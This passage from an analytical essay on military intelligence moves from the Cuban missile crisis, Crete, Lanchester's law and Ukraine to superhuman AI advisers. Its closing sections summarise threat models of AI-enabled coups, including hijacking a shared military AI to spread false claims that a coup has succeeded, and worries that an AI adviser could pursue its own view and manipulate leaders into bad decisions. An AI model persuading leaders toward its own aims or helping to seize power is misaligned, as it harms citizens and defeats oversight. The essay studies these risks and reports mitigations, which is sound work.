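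The submarines were dangerous even without an invasion. On 27 October American warships used small practice charges to force one of them, B-59, to the surface. The US Navy had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but there is no evidence that it reached the captains. In Zegart's account, B-59's captain ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo while still submerged. Morgan cites more recent research that puts the episode after the submarine surfaced, when searchlights and warning shots convinced the captain that he was under attack. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, calmed him down. The later account suggests that B-59 came less close to launching the torpedo, but that a launch was still a real risk.

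It is uncertain whether knowing more about these weapons would have made the crisis easier to settle. Better intelligence would have given Kennedy an excellent argument against invading. But he might also have had to demand that Khrushchev remove 42,000 troops and their tactical weapons, which Khrushchev could have found harder to accept. Garthoff also finds it ironic that a full picture of the Soviet force could have complicated the settlement.

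### Why Khrushchev gave way

American military superiority made the blockade possible and the threat of invasion credible. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory. But the United States had been just as superior in September, and that had not stopped Khrushchev from sending missiles to Cuba. American superiority was one of his reasons for sending them, since they would double or triple the number of warheads he could fire at American targets.

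Discovering the missiles in time let Kennedy use this superiority without firing first. Khrushchev had planned to present him with finished missile bases, and instead had to improvise. Spies and aircraft did little to show Kennedy what Khrushchev would accept; he learned that from Khrushchev's letters. The first offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev then read a translated newspaper column by Walter Lippmann, who suggested exchanging them for the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and added that demand in a second letter.

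On 27 October most of Kennedy's advisers wanted to answer only the first letter. Kennedy kept bringing up the obsolete Jupiter missiles. He publicly offered the promise not to invade Cuba, and sent his brother to tell the Soviet ambassador privately that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months. Khrushchev accepted the next morning.

The private offer made it easier for Khrushchev to retreat, but it may not have been necessary. His first letter had not asked for it, and by the 28th he had other reasons to hurry. His officers had shot down an American aircraft against orders, and Castro had urged him to launch a full nuclear strike if the Americans invaded.

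Holland suggests that if Kennedy had found the missiles later, he might have had to trade the Jupiters openly. If Holland is right, the U-2 improved the terms of the settlement. It may also have prevented a war, but nobody can know what Kennedy would have done about missiles that were already operational.

### Success or failure

Most participants and many scholars regard the crisis as an intelligence success, because the Americans found the missiles before judging any of them operational. Holland agrees, "albeit by a narrow margin". War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba* stresses that the missiles had been on the island for five weeks when the Americans found them.

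Zegart calls the episode a failure of warning. The agencies produced four major estimates on Cuba and the region between January and September 1962, all of them reassuring. She mainly blames how the agencies worked. Half a dozen of them shared responsibility for Cuba, and changing a joint estimate meant persuading all of them that they had been wrong. McCone's suspicion never appeared in an estimate because the process had no way to include a hunch without evidence. CIA analysts also misread a rule about checking reports against photographs as a ban on publishing unconfirmed reports, so they left missile reports out of the president's daily briefing.

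Her criticism of the estimates is convincing, but her explanation is less certain, and she describes some of the evidence for it as preliminary. The CIA did bring together the useful reports about San Cristóbal by late September. A decision by senior officials caused most of the delay in getting photographs after that, which fits Betts's view that decision-makers usually make the worst mistakes. Holland likewise thinks the lack of flights mattered more than the wrong prediction, since a government that keeps looking can discover that its prediction was wrong.

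Zegart is also right that a peaceful ending is poor evidence of good intelligence. Kennedy settled the crisis without learning about the tactical warheads, and if he had ordered an invasion, his troops would have faced them without warning.

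## The claim that force, not knowledge, decides wars

The photographs of Cuba gave Kennedy time, but he also had ships to blockade the island and aircraft to bomb it. In *Intelligence in War*, John Keegan argued more generally that knowledge of the enemy helps a commander but seldom decides who wins. He wrote that "ultimately, it is force, not fraud or forethought, that counts" (quoted by Warner).

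### Keegan's thesis and its forerunners

In a passage quoted in a Hoover Institution review, Keegan accepts that an army without intelligence strikes in the dark, and that the better-informed side will probably fight on better terms. But he thinks intelligence is never sufficient for victory, though it is usually necessary. In his view, two enemies who both want a battle will find each other, and intelligence rarely determines the outcome.

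One of Keegan's examples is Horatio Nelson's pursuit of a French fleet across the Mediterranean in 1798. Carr (2003) recounts in *Only one factor among many* that Nelson had little information and guessed the route wrongly, yet destroyed the fleet when he found it. Keegan also lists battles that he thinks owed nothing to better intelligence, including the defence of Malta against the Ottomans in 1565 and the American conquest of Iwo Jima in 1945. Luttwak (2004) writes in *A fight between spies and might* that Keegan credits these victories to ferocity, tenacity, courage and self-sacrifice.

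Doubts about the value of intelligence in war go back at least to the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, who wrote in *On War* (1832) that most wartime reports are false or uncertain and that fear makes them worse, so a commander has to rely on his own judgement. His objection applies less to decrypted messages, which are often the enemy's own orders. In 1991 David Kahn called intelligence "a secondary factor in war", and Warner could not think of a working historian of intelligence who disagreed.

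Kahn also took from Clausewitz the idea that defence means waiting for a blow. An attacker can choose where to strike and may need little information, but a defender needs to know where the blow will fall. If Kahn is right, intelligence should help defenders most. Yet in Keegan's best case the well-informed defenders lost, which is hard to explain for anyone who believes in the power of foreknowledge.

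### Crete, May 1941

After conquering mainland Greece in April 1941, Germany controlled the air around Crete but not the sea, so it planned to drop paratroopers on the island, capture an airfield and fly in mountain troops. Bletchley was reading the German air force's Enigma messages. By mid-May, decrypts had given the island's commander, Major-General Bernard Freyberg of New Zealand, the approximate date, the order of the landings and the main German objectives, including the airfields at Maleme, Rethymno and Heraklion. Freyberg reportedly remarked that the paratroopers were "dead on time" when they appeared during his breakfast on 20 May.

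He had about 42,000 British, Australian, New Zealand and Greek soldiers to meet some 22,000 attackers. But many of his men had escaped from the mainland without their artillery, vehicles or radios, and the last British fighter aircraft had left the island the day before the attack.

The defenders shot many of the paratroopers in the air or as they searched for their weapons. One German battalion of about 600 men lost around 400 dead on the first day, and by evening the Germans had not secured any of the three airfields.

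The Germans gained Maleme because of a mistake that night. Lieutenant Colonel Leslie Andrew, whose New Zealand battalion held the hill above the airfield, had lost contact with his forward companies and believed the Germans had overrun them. He withdrew from the hill while some of those companies were still holding out. The next afternoon, German transport aircraft began landing mountain troops on the runway under artillery fire. Freyberg had learned the enemy's plan from Ultra, but Andrew could not learn from it what was happening to his own men a short distance away.

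Freyberg might still have retaken the airfield with a quick counterattack, but he was worried about an invasion by sea. Intelligence summaries had overstated the number of troops coming by ship. On 21 May he received a decrypt that mentioned an attack on the town of Canea and then, separately, a landing from small ships. The historian Antony Beevor argues that Freyberg read these as one operation and expected a landing near Canea. One of the two battalions chosen for the counterattack had to guard the coast until another unit relieved it. The counterattack began hours late and failed after daylight exposed the men to German aircraft. Meanwhile the Royal Navy had scattered the convoy, which was carrying only about 2,300 men, many of them in fishing boats.

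In a biography defending Freyberg, his son Paul wrote that his father had wanted to put troops on the undefended ground west of Maleme, but that his superiors had forbidden it because acting on Ultra alone might have exposed the source. The claim depends heavily on what Freyberg told his son long afterwards. Even if it is true, it does not explain the delay on 21 May.

By 1 June the Germans had captured the island and about 12,000 prisoners, and the Royal Navy had lost three cruisers and six destroyers. But the Germans had about 4,000 dead or missing and had lost more than 200 aircraft, and Hitler never ordered another airborne invasion on that scale. Foreknowledge greatly increased German losses but did not prevent the German victory.

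Crete supports Keegan less than it seems to. The troops at Rethymno and Heraklion had the same warning and kept the Germans off their airfields until the battle was lost elsewhere. If Andrew had stayed on his hill for one more night, historians might now cite Crete as a triumph of intelligence. The defenders had more men as well as more information, so they were not simply overwhelmed by a larger army. They lacked aircraft, heavy weapons and working radios.

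### Lanchester's square law

There is also a mathematical argument for Keegan's view. During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled a battle in which every unit on each side can fire at any unit on the other. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the result. Suppose R red units fight G green ones. Each red unit destroys r green units an hour, and each green unit destroys g red ones. Then

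red losses per hour = g × G

green losses per hour = r × R

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

r × R² − g × G² = constant

A side's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The difference between the two sides' strengths never changes, so the side that starts with more strength wins. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

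*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), considers how AI might affect the contest between quantity and quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises the report's historical example. In 1945 the German Me 262 jet fighter was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, but three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled this advantage, because the effect of numbers is squared (3² = 9). The RAND team suspects that nine to one is about as large an edge as anyone could get over a sophisticated opponent.

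The team also imagines 300 robotic fighters, each nine times as effective as its opponents, against 950 cheaper drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones win, and by the formula the number that survive is the square root of the difference, or about 304. The fighters destroy about 646 drones and lose all 300 of their own, a ratio of roughly two to one. They would need to match the drones in number to start out killing nine for each fighter lost.

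The law also makes cheap weapons look very attractive. The team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 jet costs 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter would. A government could therefore buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters for the same money, and each J-20 would have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as effective as a robotic fighter to match them.

However, MacKay acknowledges that the law fits recorded battles poorly. Analysts have tried a more general version, in which strength is quality multiplied by numbers raised to the power α, and estimated α from data. Figures that MacKay cites from one analysis of many battles imply an α of about 0.7. An army would then need about 23 times the numbers (9^(1/0.7)), rather than three times, to cancel a ninefold advantage in quality. Other analysts have found very different values, and armies do not keep good hourly records during heavy fighting.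 The threefold figure is best treated as the prediction of one simple model.

### Choosing who fights

Lanchester's model also assumes that everyone fights at once. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists other things that can affect the course of a real battle, including weather, errors of judgement, luck and intelligence. Intelligence can matter a lot even within the model, because a commander who knows where the enemy's units are may be able to fight them separately.

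MacKay gives an example in which red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. If all the units fight at once, red wins, since 2² is more than 3. If green can fight the two halves of the red force one at a time, green wins with nearly 60 percent of its units left. In general, splitting an enemy into N equal parts and fighting them one after another divides the enemy's strength by N.

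The same manoeuvre would reverse the result of RAND's air battle. If the 300 fighters fought the drones one group of 475 at a time, they would have about 255 aircraft left after destroying the first group and about 200 after destroying the second. Knowing when and where to attack each group would help them as much as doubling the quality of every aircraft, but only if they were fast enough to reach the first group before the second joined it.

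Some of the battles in Elder's reply to Keegan followed this pattern. At Tannenberg in 1914, one German army faced two Russian armies, each about its own size. By the square law, the Germans would have had to be more than four times as effective as the Russians to beat both armies together, but just over twice as effective would have been enough to beat them one at a time. An intercepted, unencrypted message showed that one Russian army needed at least three days to reach the other. This let the Germans concentrate against the second army and encircle it.

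At the First Battle of Bull Run in 1861, intelligence helped the weaker side unite its forces. About 36,000 Union soldiers were preparing to march on 21,000 Confederates at Manassas in Virginia. Another 12,800 Confederates were near Harpers Ferry, and their government would let them move only if an attack was imminent. On 10 July Rose Greenhow, a Confederate spy in Washington, reported the date of the advance, but the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, still refused to move them. She confirmed the date on the 16th, and he sent the reinforcements by rail. If all of them had arrived, the Union's advantage under the square law would have fallen from 2.9 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1.

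Surprise can also destroy enemy units before they fight. In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel knew the layout of the Egyptian air bases, the pilots' morning routine and when senior officers would be away. Its aircraft struck on the first morning and destroyed more than 300 of Egypt's 420 combat aircraft, mostly on the ground. Israel had about 200 aircraft before the attack. If the two sides were equal in quality and strength grows with the square of numbers, Egypt began 4.4 times as strong as Israel. With 120 aircraft left, it was less than half as strong. The order of strikes had mattered in the same way in the carrier battle at Midway.

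Luttwak, an American strategist, argues that war is difficult mainly because the enemy reacts, and that surprise is so powerful because, while it lasts, the enemy is "nothing but an inert set of targets". He concludes that Keegan is right only about head-on battles of attrition, and that even those often depended on intelligence. At Stalingrad, after months of street fighting, Soviet forces broke through the weak flanks of the German 6th Army and trapped 200,000 men. The Germans had not known that Stalin had enough reserves for a large offensive.

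Stalingrad supports Luttwak's argument, although the Soviet Union needed reserves as well as secrecy. Some of his other claims go too far. He suggests that if the Americans had uncovered the Japanese plan in 1941, the battleships at Pearl Harbor could have slipped out and attacked the carriers, ending the Pacific war within months. But the battleships were slower than the carriers and probably safer in the shallow harbour.

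### What the choice of examples hides

In many of Keegan's examples there was little left to discover. The attackers at Malta and Iwo Jima knew which island they wanted, and the defenders could not leave. Because he studies battles, Keegan also misses the ones that intelligence helped people avoid, as when the Admiralty steered a convoy around a group of U-boats it knew about.

Elder uses five battles to argue that inferior forces can win if their leaders have accurate intelligence that they trust enough to act on. But he includes no well-informed losers, and no battle that a smaller army won without knowing much. Intelligence was useful at Inchon, the American landing behind North Korean lines in September 1950, because a naval officer, Eugene Clark, found that the mud flats in the original plan would not bear the weight of armed marines. But Inchon hardly fits Elder's thesis about inferior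 forces, since planners expected too few defenders nearby to offer much resistance.

The Hoover Institution reviewer points out that some of Keegan's own cases support his opponents. Stonewall Jackson, the Confederate general, held off stronger Union forces in Virginia's Shenandoah Valley in 1862 for as long as he knew the ground better than they did. Keegan treats his eventual defeat as evidence that force prevails, but the reviewer thinks it shows how much Jackson gained from his knowledge. The reviewer also objects that if a historian breaks every battle into many small causes, none of them will look decisive. This criticism is fair, and it applies equally to any single element of force, such as tanks.

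Keegan also gives only two pages to the 1991 Gulf War. The reviewer estimates that fifty years earlier a tank had at best a 20 percent chance of destroying another with one shot, and that the chance is now about 90 percent. This makes finding the target more valuable. If a crew finds its target half the time, perfect intelligence raises its chance of success from 10 to 20 percent with the old gun, but from 45 to 90 percent with the new one. The war itself is weaker evidence of intelligence's value, because the American-led coalition had better aircraft, tanks and training as well as better information.

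The British hunt for Germany's V-weapons supports both sides of the argument. Keegan emphasises that finding the research station at Peenemünde would have been useless without bombers to attack it. Germany still launched 10,492 V-1 flying bombs, which killed 6,184 people. Luttwak replies that British scientists, including Churchill's favourite adviser, had long rejected good evidence about the V-2 rocket. They did not realise that the Germans were using liquid fuel and calculated that such a rocket would have to be impossibly large, so the adviser's expertise delayed the use of the intelligence.

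### The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 is a good recent test, because the United States knew much about it beforehand. American agencies had penetrated Russia's political and military leadership, and by October 2021 they expected a major attack. In December they estimated that Russia had deployed 70,000 troops near Ukraine and could have up to 175,000 there early in 2022. They were less exact about the date. Officials suggested 20 January, and President Joe Biden later told allies that the attack might come on 16 February.

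Revealing an attacker's plan will not deter him if he thinks he can bear the consequences. American officials told Russia that they knew of the build-up and threatened serious consequences, but President Vladimir Putin invaded Ukraine anyway. Polianskii, in *Inside Vladimir Putin's Hall of Mirrors*, argues that Moscow expected the West's involvement to be minimal and mostly verbal.

The warnings also did not fully prepare Ukraine. When Biden told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that the Russians were going to invade, Zelensky reportedly replied, "No they aren't." Ukrainian commanders expected the main attack in the eastern Donbas region, where fighting had continued since 2014, and thought the Russian troops north of Kyiv were a diversion. Russia therefore began the war with twelve times as many troops as Ukraine in the north, and achieved tactical surprise in its helicopter assault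 on Hostomel airport, near Kyiv.

Zelensky also had reasons to avoid raising the alarm publicly. Ukraine put the economic cost of the invasion scare at more than $15 billion, and he feared that people would flee and make the country easier to conquer. But his commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilise faster, and some military preparations would have caused little panic. Responsibility is still disputed. In Vyshnevskyi (2026), *Попередження, які не спрацювали* ("Warnings That Did Not Work"), a Ukrainian journalist discusses an interview from that October in which Zelensky blamed Biden for the fatal mistake, although Washington had been telling Kyiv about Putin's plans for four months.

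Many Western European governments did not believe the warnings either. French military intelligence had followed the build-up closely but thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had better options. It changed its mind only the evening before the attack. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began, and special forces reportedly had to get him out.

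For *Blinded by Bias*, Sweijs, van Aken and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 senior officials and advisers from NATO and five of its member states to find out why. *Western Blind Spot* (2025), a summary by HCSS, the Dutch think tank that published the study, lists seven biases. For example, policymakers had no recent experience of a large war in Europe and expected another limited Russian incursion. They assumed that Putin would weigh the downsides of war as they did. Some avoided facing the threat because taking it seriously would have meant expensive decisions, and others were afraid of provoking Russia.

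These explanations are plausible, but officials who misjudged a war may misremember how they reasoned before it. With seven biases to choose from, a researcher could also explain almost any mistake. A simpler explanation of the French case is that the analysts were right about the cost but wrong to assume that Putin knew it. Similarly, Sherman Kent's staff could not believe in 1962 that Khrushchev could make a mistake.

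The warnings were more useful for organising a response. In *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*, Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) credit them with giving Western governments time to prepare sanctions, supply weapons and work towards a common position. British officials who wanted to send Ukraine NLAW anti-tank missiles could use the intelligence to support their case. The United States and Britain also published some of what they knew, including an alleged Russian plan to install a new government in Kyiv, which made it harder for Russia to justify the attack with false stories. In 1941, by contrast, British officials hid from the Soviet ambassador that their warnings came from Enigma.

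It is hard to say how much this preparation contributed to Ukraine's survival. The agencies that predicted the invasion also expected Kyiv to fall quickly, and American officials reportedly offered to evacuate Zelensky. *The Russia-Ukraine War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls expert judgements of the two armies "wildly at variance with reality". Analysts could count tanks from photographs, but they had no comparable way to measure how hard Ukrainians would fight. If they had judged this better, governments might have sent more weapons before the invasion.

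Keegan tended to combine the claims that numbers win wars and that willpower does, but the fighting around Kyiv separates them. Under the square law, Ukrainian troops outnumbered twelve to one would have to be 144 times as effective as the Russians to hold them off. They held Kyiv partly because Russia could not use all its troops at once and Ukraine could send reinforcements. Determined resistance also mattered, as Keegan would have expected.

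Russia's ignorance also helped Ukraine. Putin believed that Ukrainians would put up little resistance, and his intelligence services seem to have encouraged this belief. Russian units brought supplies for only a few days, and some soldiers packed dress uniforms for a victory parade. If Putin had been better informed, he might have planned a different campaign or not invaded at all. Keegan's thesis largely leaves out this possibility, because it concerns what happens once two enemies are fighting. Warner's complaint that Keegan omitted the intelligence national leaders use is therefore a serious one.

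Gustafson and colleagues argue that an attacker soon loses its initial advantage in intelligence, and that the two sides tend to become equally good at it over time. As this happens, Keegan's view should fit the war better, because neither side can rely on knowing more. In December 2026, nearly five years after Russia invaded Ukraine, the CIA director did not expect Russia to end the war that winter (PBS News, *CIA chief says Russia won't end Ukraine war this winter*, 2026).

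Even in a long war of attrition, a single warning can save lives. CBS News' *U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes* (2026) cites sources who said Washington may not have passed on intelligence about attacks that killed six people and cut off power to 600,000. If they are right, Ukraine's access to these warnings depended on Washington's willingness to share them.

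## How far the cases carry over to a superhuman AI adviser

A superhuman adviser could draw up plans, argue for them and work for every department at once, so it might be far more useful than any codebreaking bureau. But rival governments might have similar advisers, and the advice might be wrong or serve someone else's aims.

### What sole access might give a small group

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers.

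Numbers and speed are a large part of their argument. If such an AI needed no more computation than a human brain, they estimate that a leading company could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030. The copies would never sleep, so they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. In one day, a copy might do as much thinking as a person does in a month or a year. President Kennedy and his advisers had six days to privately discuss the missiles in Cuba. At that speed, an AI would have had the equivalent of six months to six years.

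Very few people will probably have access to the best systems. Rising costs may leave only one or two developers, and they may withhold their most dangerous systems from the public. A chief executive or head of state could then demand unrestricted use for security reasons. That leader could ask the AI how to win elections, exploit legal loopholes and remove the checks on their power without being found out.

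Their most dramatic scenarios involve more than advice. In one, robots that obey a single leader replace human soldiers. In another, a company with automated factories builds an army of tiny drones. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse illegal orders, and these machines would remove that check. If the AI only gives advice, people still have to carry it out, so the check remains and the argument is weaker than it is for AI that controls weapons. But a plotter may not need many helpers, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out. He could also ask the adviser how to get loyal robots into the army.

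### Why a perfect mind might still lose

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects much smaller gains for the first country to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. He argues that each side in a war learns to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose. When Germany conquered France in 1940, it deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had realized this sooner, they could have cut off the attacking army. An AI might have found the best plan available, but that plan could still have failed.

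Some of his other limits have little to do with thinking. Dispersed, hidden and well-prepared defenders make even the cheapest attack expensive. In Ukraine, both sides answered drones with jammers and netting. An army that relied on AI would also have to keep replacing equipment as the enemy found ways to destroy it. Winning battles also doesn't guarantee political success. The United States had plenty of military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

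Weisiger also thinks that AGI would not protect a country from a rival's nuclear weapons, because such weapons are easier to hide than to find and one successful strike could do intolerable damage. James Fearon agrees in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. He doubts that AI could make a disarming strike reliable, since nobody could test it in the real world and the defender could use decoys. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

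Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, concentrates on forecasting. AI cannot analyse secrets that nobody has collected, and North Korea, for example, remains very hard to spy on. It also cannot help people who refuse to change their minds. In 1973 the head of Israeli military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not dare to cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. Brenner's most general point is that the future is not settled yet. Governments, unlike the weather, also react to each other's moves. This rules out perfect warning, but an adviser could be very valuable without it. Patrick Blackett's group studied past losses and found that larger convoys were safer, without predicting what the Germans would do next.

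Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, questions whether great intelligence leads to power. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals, he points out, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists have plenty of it but do not run the world. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate. He therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary ways, and does not expect a single AI to outwit the world. A reader replied that an AI can copy itself and share its memories, so a single AI is already a collective.

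His argument counts against an AI, or a lone scientist, that wants power for itself, but much less against a president who has sole use of the AI, because the president already has authority. Frederick Lindemann's influence similarly depended on Churchill's authority.

### Facts, plans and inventions

If an enemy is truly unpredictable, knowing a secret can help more than reasoning well. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two beaches, and the defender can guard only one. No amount of reasoning will let the defender guess right more than half the time, but decrypting the landing order would raise his chance to almost 100 percent. Chester Nimitz had such information before Midway, and a cleverer staff without it might reasonably have expected the Japanese to attack Fiji.

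But few commanders choose at random. If habit leads the attacker to choose the northern beach 70 percent of the time, an adviser that spots the habit can guess right 70 percent of the time. Small advantages also add up. A side with a 60 percent chance of winning each of 25 independent engagements will win most of them about 85 percent of the time. Weisiger's argument is a good reason not to expect one perfect stroke, but a weaker reason to rule out steady gains like those the Allies got from Ultra.

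AI already helps commanders get facts sooner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to identify targets. Twenty people using it performed about as well as an Iraq War targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, it reportedly took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days. This is a real gain, since Keegan thought delivery was often the hardest of his five stages, but faster delivery would not have helped Stalin, who had the warnings for months.

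An adviser might also uncover secrets itself. Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to far outdo people at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. But he points out that it would have no reliable way into a computer cut off from outside networks.

A superhuman adviser could also produce new ideas, and some would be easy to check. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and a single flight could check R. V. Jones's claim about German radio beams. Nobody can check a war plan this way before using it, so governments will probably accept an adviser's scientific ideas sooner than its strategies. A new weapon would still need factories, though, as the atomic bomb did.

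Alex de Waal, who studies conflict at Tufts University, used AI to make a political forecast in the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*. After the United States had joined Israel in attacking Iran, he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write the memo that the national security adviser could have sent beforehand. He told it to use only material from 26 February 2026 or earlier. Within about four minutes, Claude wrote that Iran would quickly close the Strait of Hormuz and gave a rapid collapse of the Iranian government a 10 to 15 percent chance. According to Brenner, President Donald Trump had been certain that the government would collapse before it could close the strait.

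This is a weak test, because de Waal already knew the outcome when he chose the question, and Claude may have known it too. One memo also cannot show how often such forecasts are right.

### How much skill can make up for missing pieces

Chess gives a rough idea of how many resources a cleverer side can do without. When players are badly matched, the stronger one can start with some pieces missing, which is called giving odds. titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, describes an amateur's games at odds against Stockfish, a superhuman chess program. The amateur's rating was about 1,100 and Stockfish's was 3,549. If d is the difference between two ratings, the weaker player's expected score is

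1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

which here is about one in 1.3 million. Yet when Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it lacked two bishops, titotal won two out of four. When it lacked only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

titotal concludes that at some level of material disadvantage, no amount of intelligence is enough. But Stockfish plays as though its opponent will always find the best reply, so it does not go out of its way to set traps for a weak one. Developers have since adapted another program, Leela, for games at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a human with an extra queen must be close to the level of an international master just to break even with it in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. titotal would almost certainly lose such a match.

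Human players do better with more time. In the Jerusalem tournament, strong club players and masters had 90 minutes each, while Leela moved at blitz speed and usually started without a rook. It won 18 of 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5. Every human who won had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent. Even top grandmasters struggle in blitz. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost a match at rook odds by 9.5 to 4.5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Of the titled players who tried, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, finished ahead, by 20 to 14.

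These results weaken titotal's conclusion but don't overturn it. How much material a weaker player needs depends on how well the stronger side exploits human mistakes and how long the weaker side has to think. But in chess both sides see the whole board, and the program chooses all its own moves. An adviser in a war would lack some of the facts and would depend on people to carry out its advice.

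### Whether people follow the advice

In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested an adviser of this sort in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, write their moves in secret and reveal them at the same time. Their program, PHOLUS, advised players to do what CICERO, an AI with superhuman skill at the game, would have done in their position. In twelve games with 41 people, they decided at random each turn whether a player would receive advice on moves, messages to other players, both or neither.

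| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

The novices had never played before, but with both kinds of advice they did about as well as the veterans. In five games where novices received both, only one player was eliminated before the end, compared with three or four in a typical game. Gu and colleagues think reading the advice helped even when players did not follow it.

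It is less clear whether the veterans were wrong to refuse so much of the advice. CICERO won eight of the twelve games, but it probably held 43 of the 84 seats, so it would have won about six if it were no better than the humans. PHOLUS also sometimes misjudged what a player wanted, for example by recommending an attack on a country the player hoped to make an ally. Twelve games are too few to measure the benefit precisely.

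Soldiers may respond to AI advice differently than the public does. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. They followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, about the same as the public.

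That last figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the study counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. The percentage comes from 516 trials, about the number of times cadets received AI advice in the easier rounds (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include cadets whose first answer was already right.

Identifying aircraft is also very different from choosing a strategy. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. They trusted it more if it served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and was subject to international oversight. In a crisis, officers may not act as their survey answers suggest.

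Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, think the best plans will be the hardest to trust. In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses Grant cut his army off from its supplies to attack Vicksburg from the rear. William Sherman, one of his best commanders, expected disaster but trusted Grant and obeyed, and Vicksburg fell. An AI might propose an equally strange plan but be unable to give a true explanation that a commander could follow. Hill and Blair cite a 2024 Carnegie Endowment simulation of a Taiwan crisis, in which leaders delayed decisions while they questioned the AI's logic.

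One recommendation is to check AI systems against each other instead of relying on explanations. Artillery crews fire only when separate calculations agree, and a commander could likewise act only when several independently developed AIs reach similar conclusions. If the AIs disagreed, people would investigate why.

Independence is hard to achieve, though. Suppose each of three AIs is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 1 of every 1,000 cases. If half of each AI's errors come from a shared flaw in their training data, all three are wrong in about 1 of every 20. The method could also rule out the brilliant plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to use. If Grant had needed Sherman's agreement, he might never have marched on Vicksburg.

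An intercepted message could not argue with Stalin, but a superhuman adviser could learn what a leader finds convincing, answer his objections and try again the next day. Brenner expects AGI to be very persuasive, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that AI cannot help with closed minds. He worries that it would have a point of view and defend it. This is a serious danger because the adviser could also talk a leader into a bad decision.

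### One adviser for every department

Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, imagine an AI system with a seat at a meeting of the US president's National Security Council. It could attend every other meeting in the government at the same time. In 1941, an adviser with access to all the files in Washington might have connected Tokyo's request for a grid of Pearl Harbor with the message that set a time of 1 p.m. It could also have told Admiral Kimmel to search to the north without revealing that the Americans were reading Japanese ciphers, although he might have ignored an unexplained order.

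But if everyone uses the same adviser, they all get its mistakes. Brenner expects competing AI systems within a government to disagree and thinks a consensus among them would make surprise more likely.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, most people in a military use the same AI for strategic advice. A few officers hack into it and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Coups often succeed by looking inevitable, so officers who believed the message might not resist. To reduce this risk, Forethought recommends developing military AI with systems from several independent suppliers. It also recommends giving legislators and auditors access to the same strategic advice as the executive.

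### Rivals with advisers of their own

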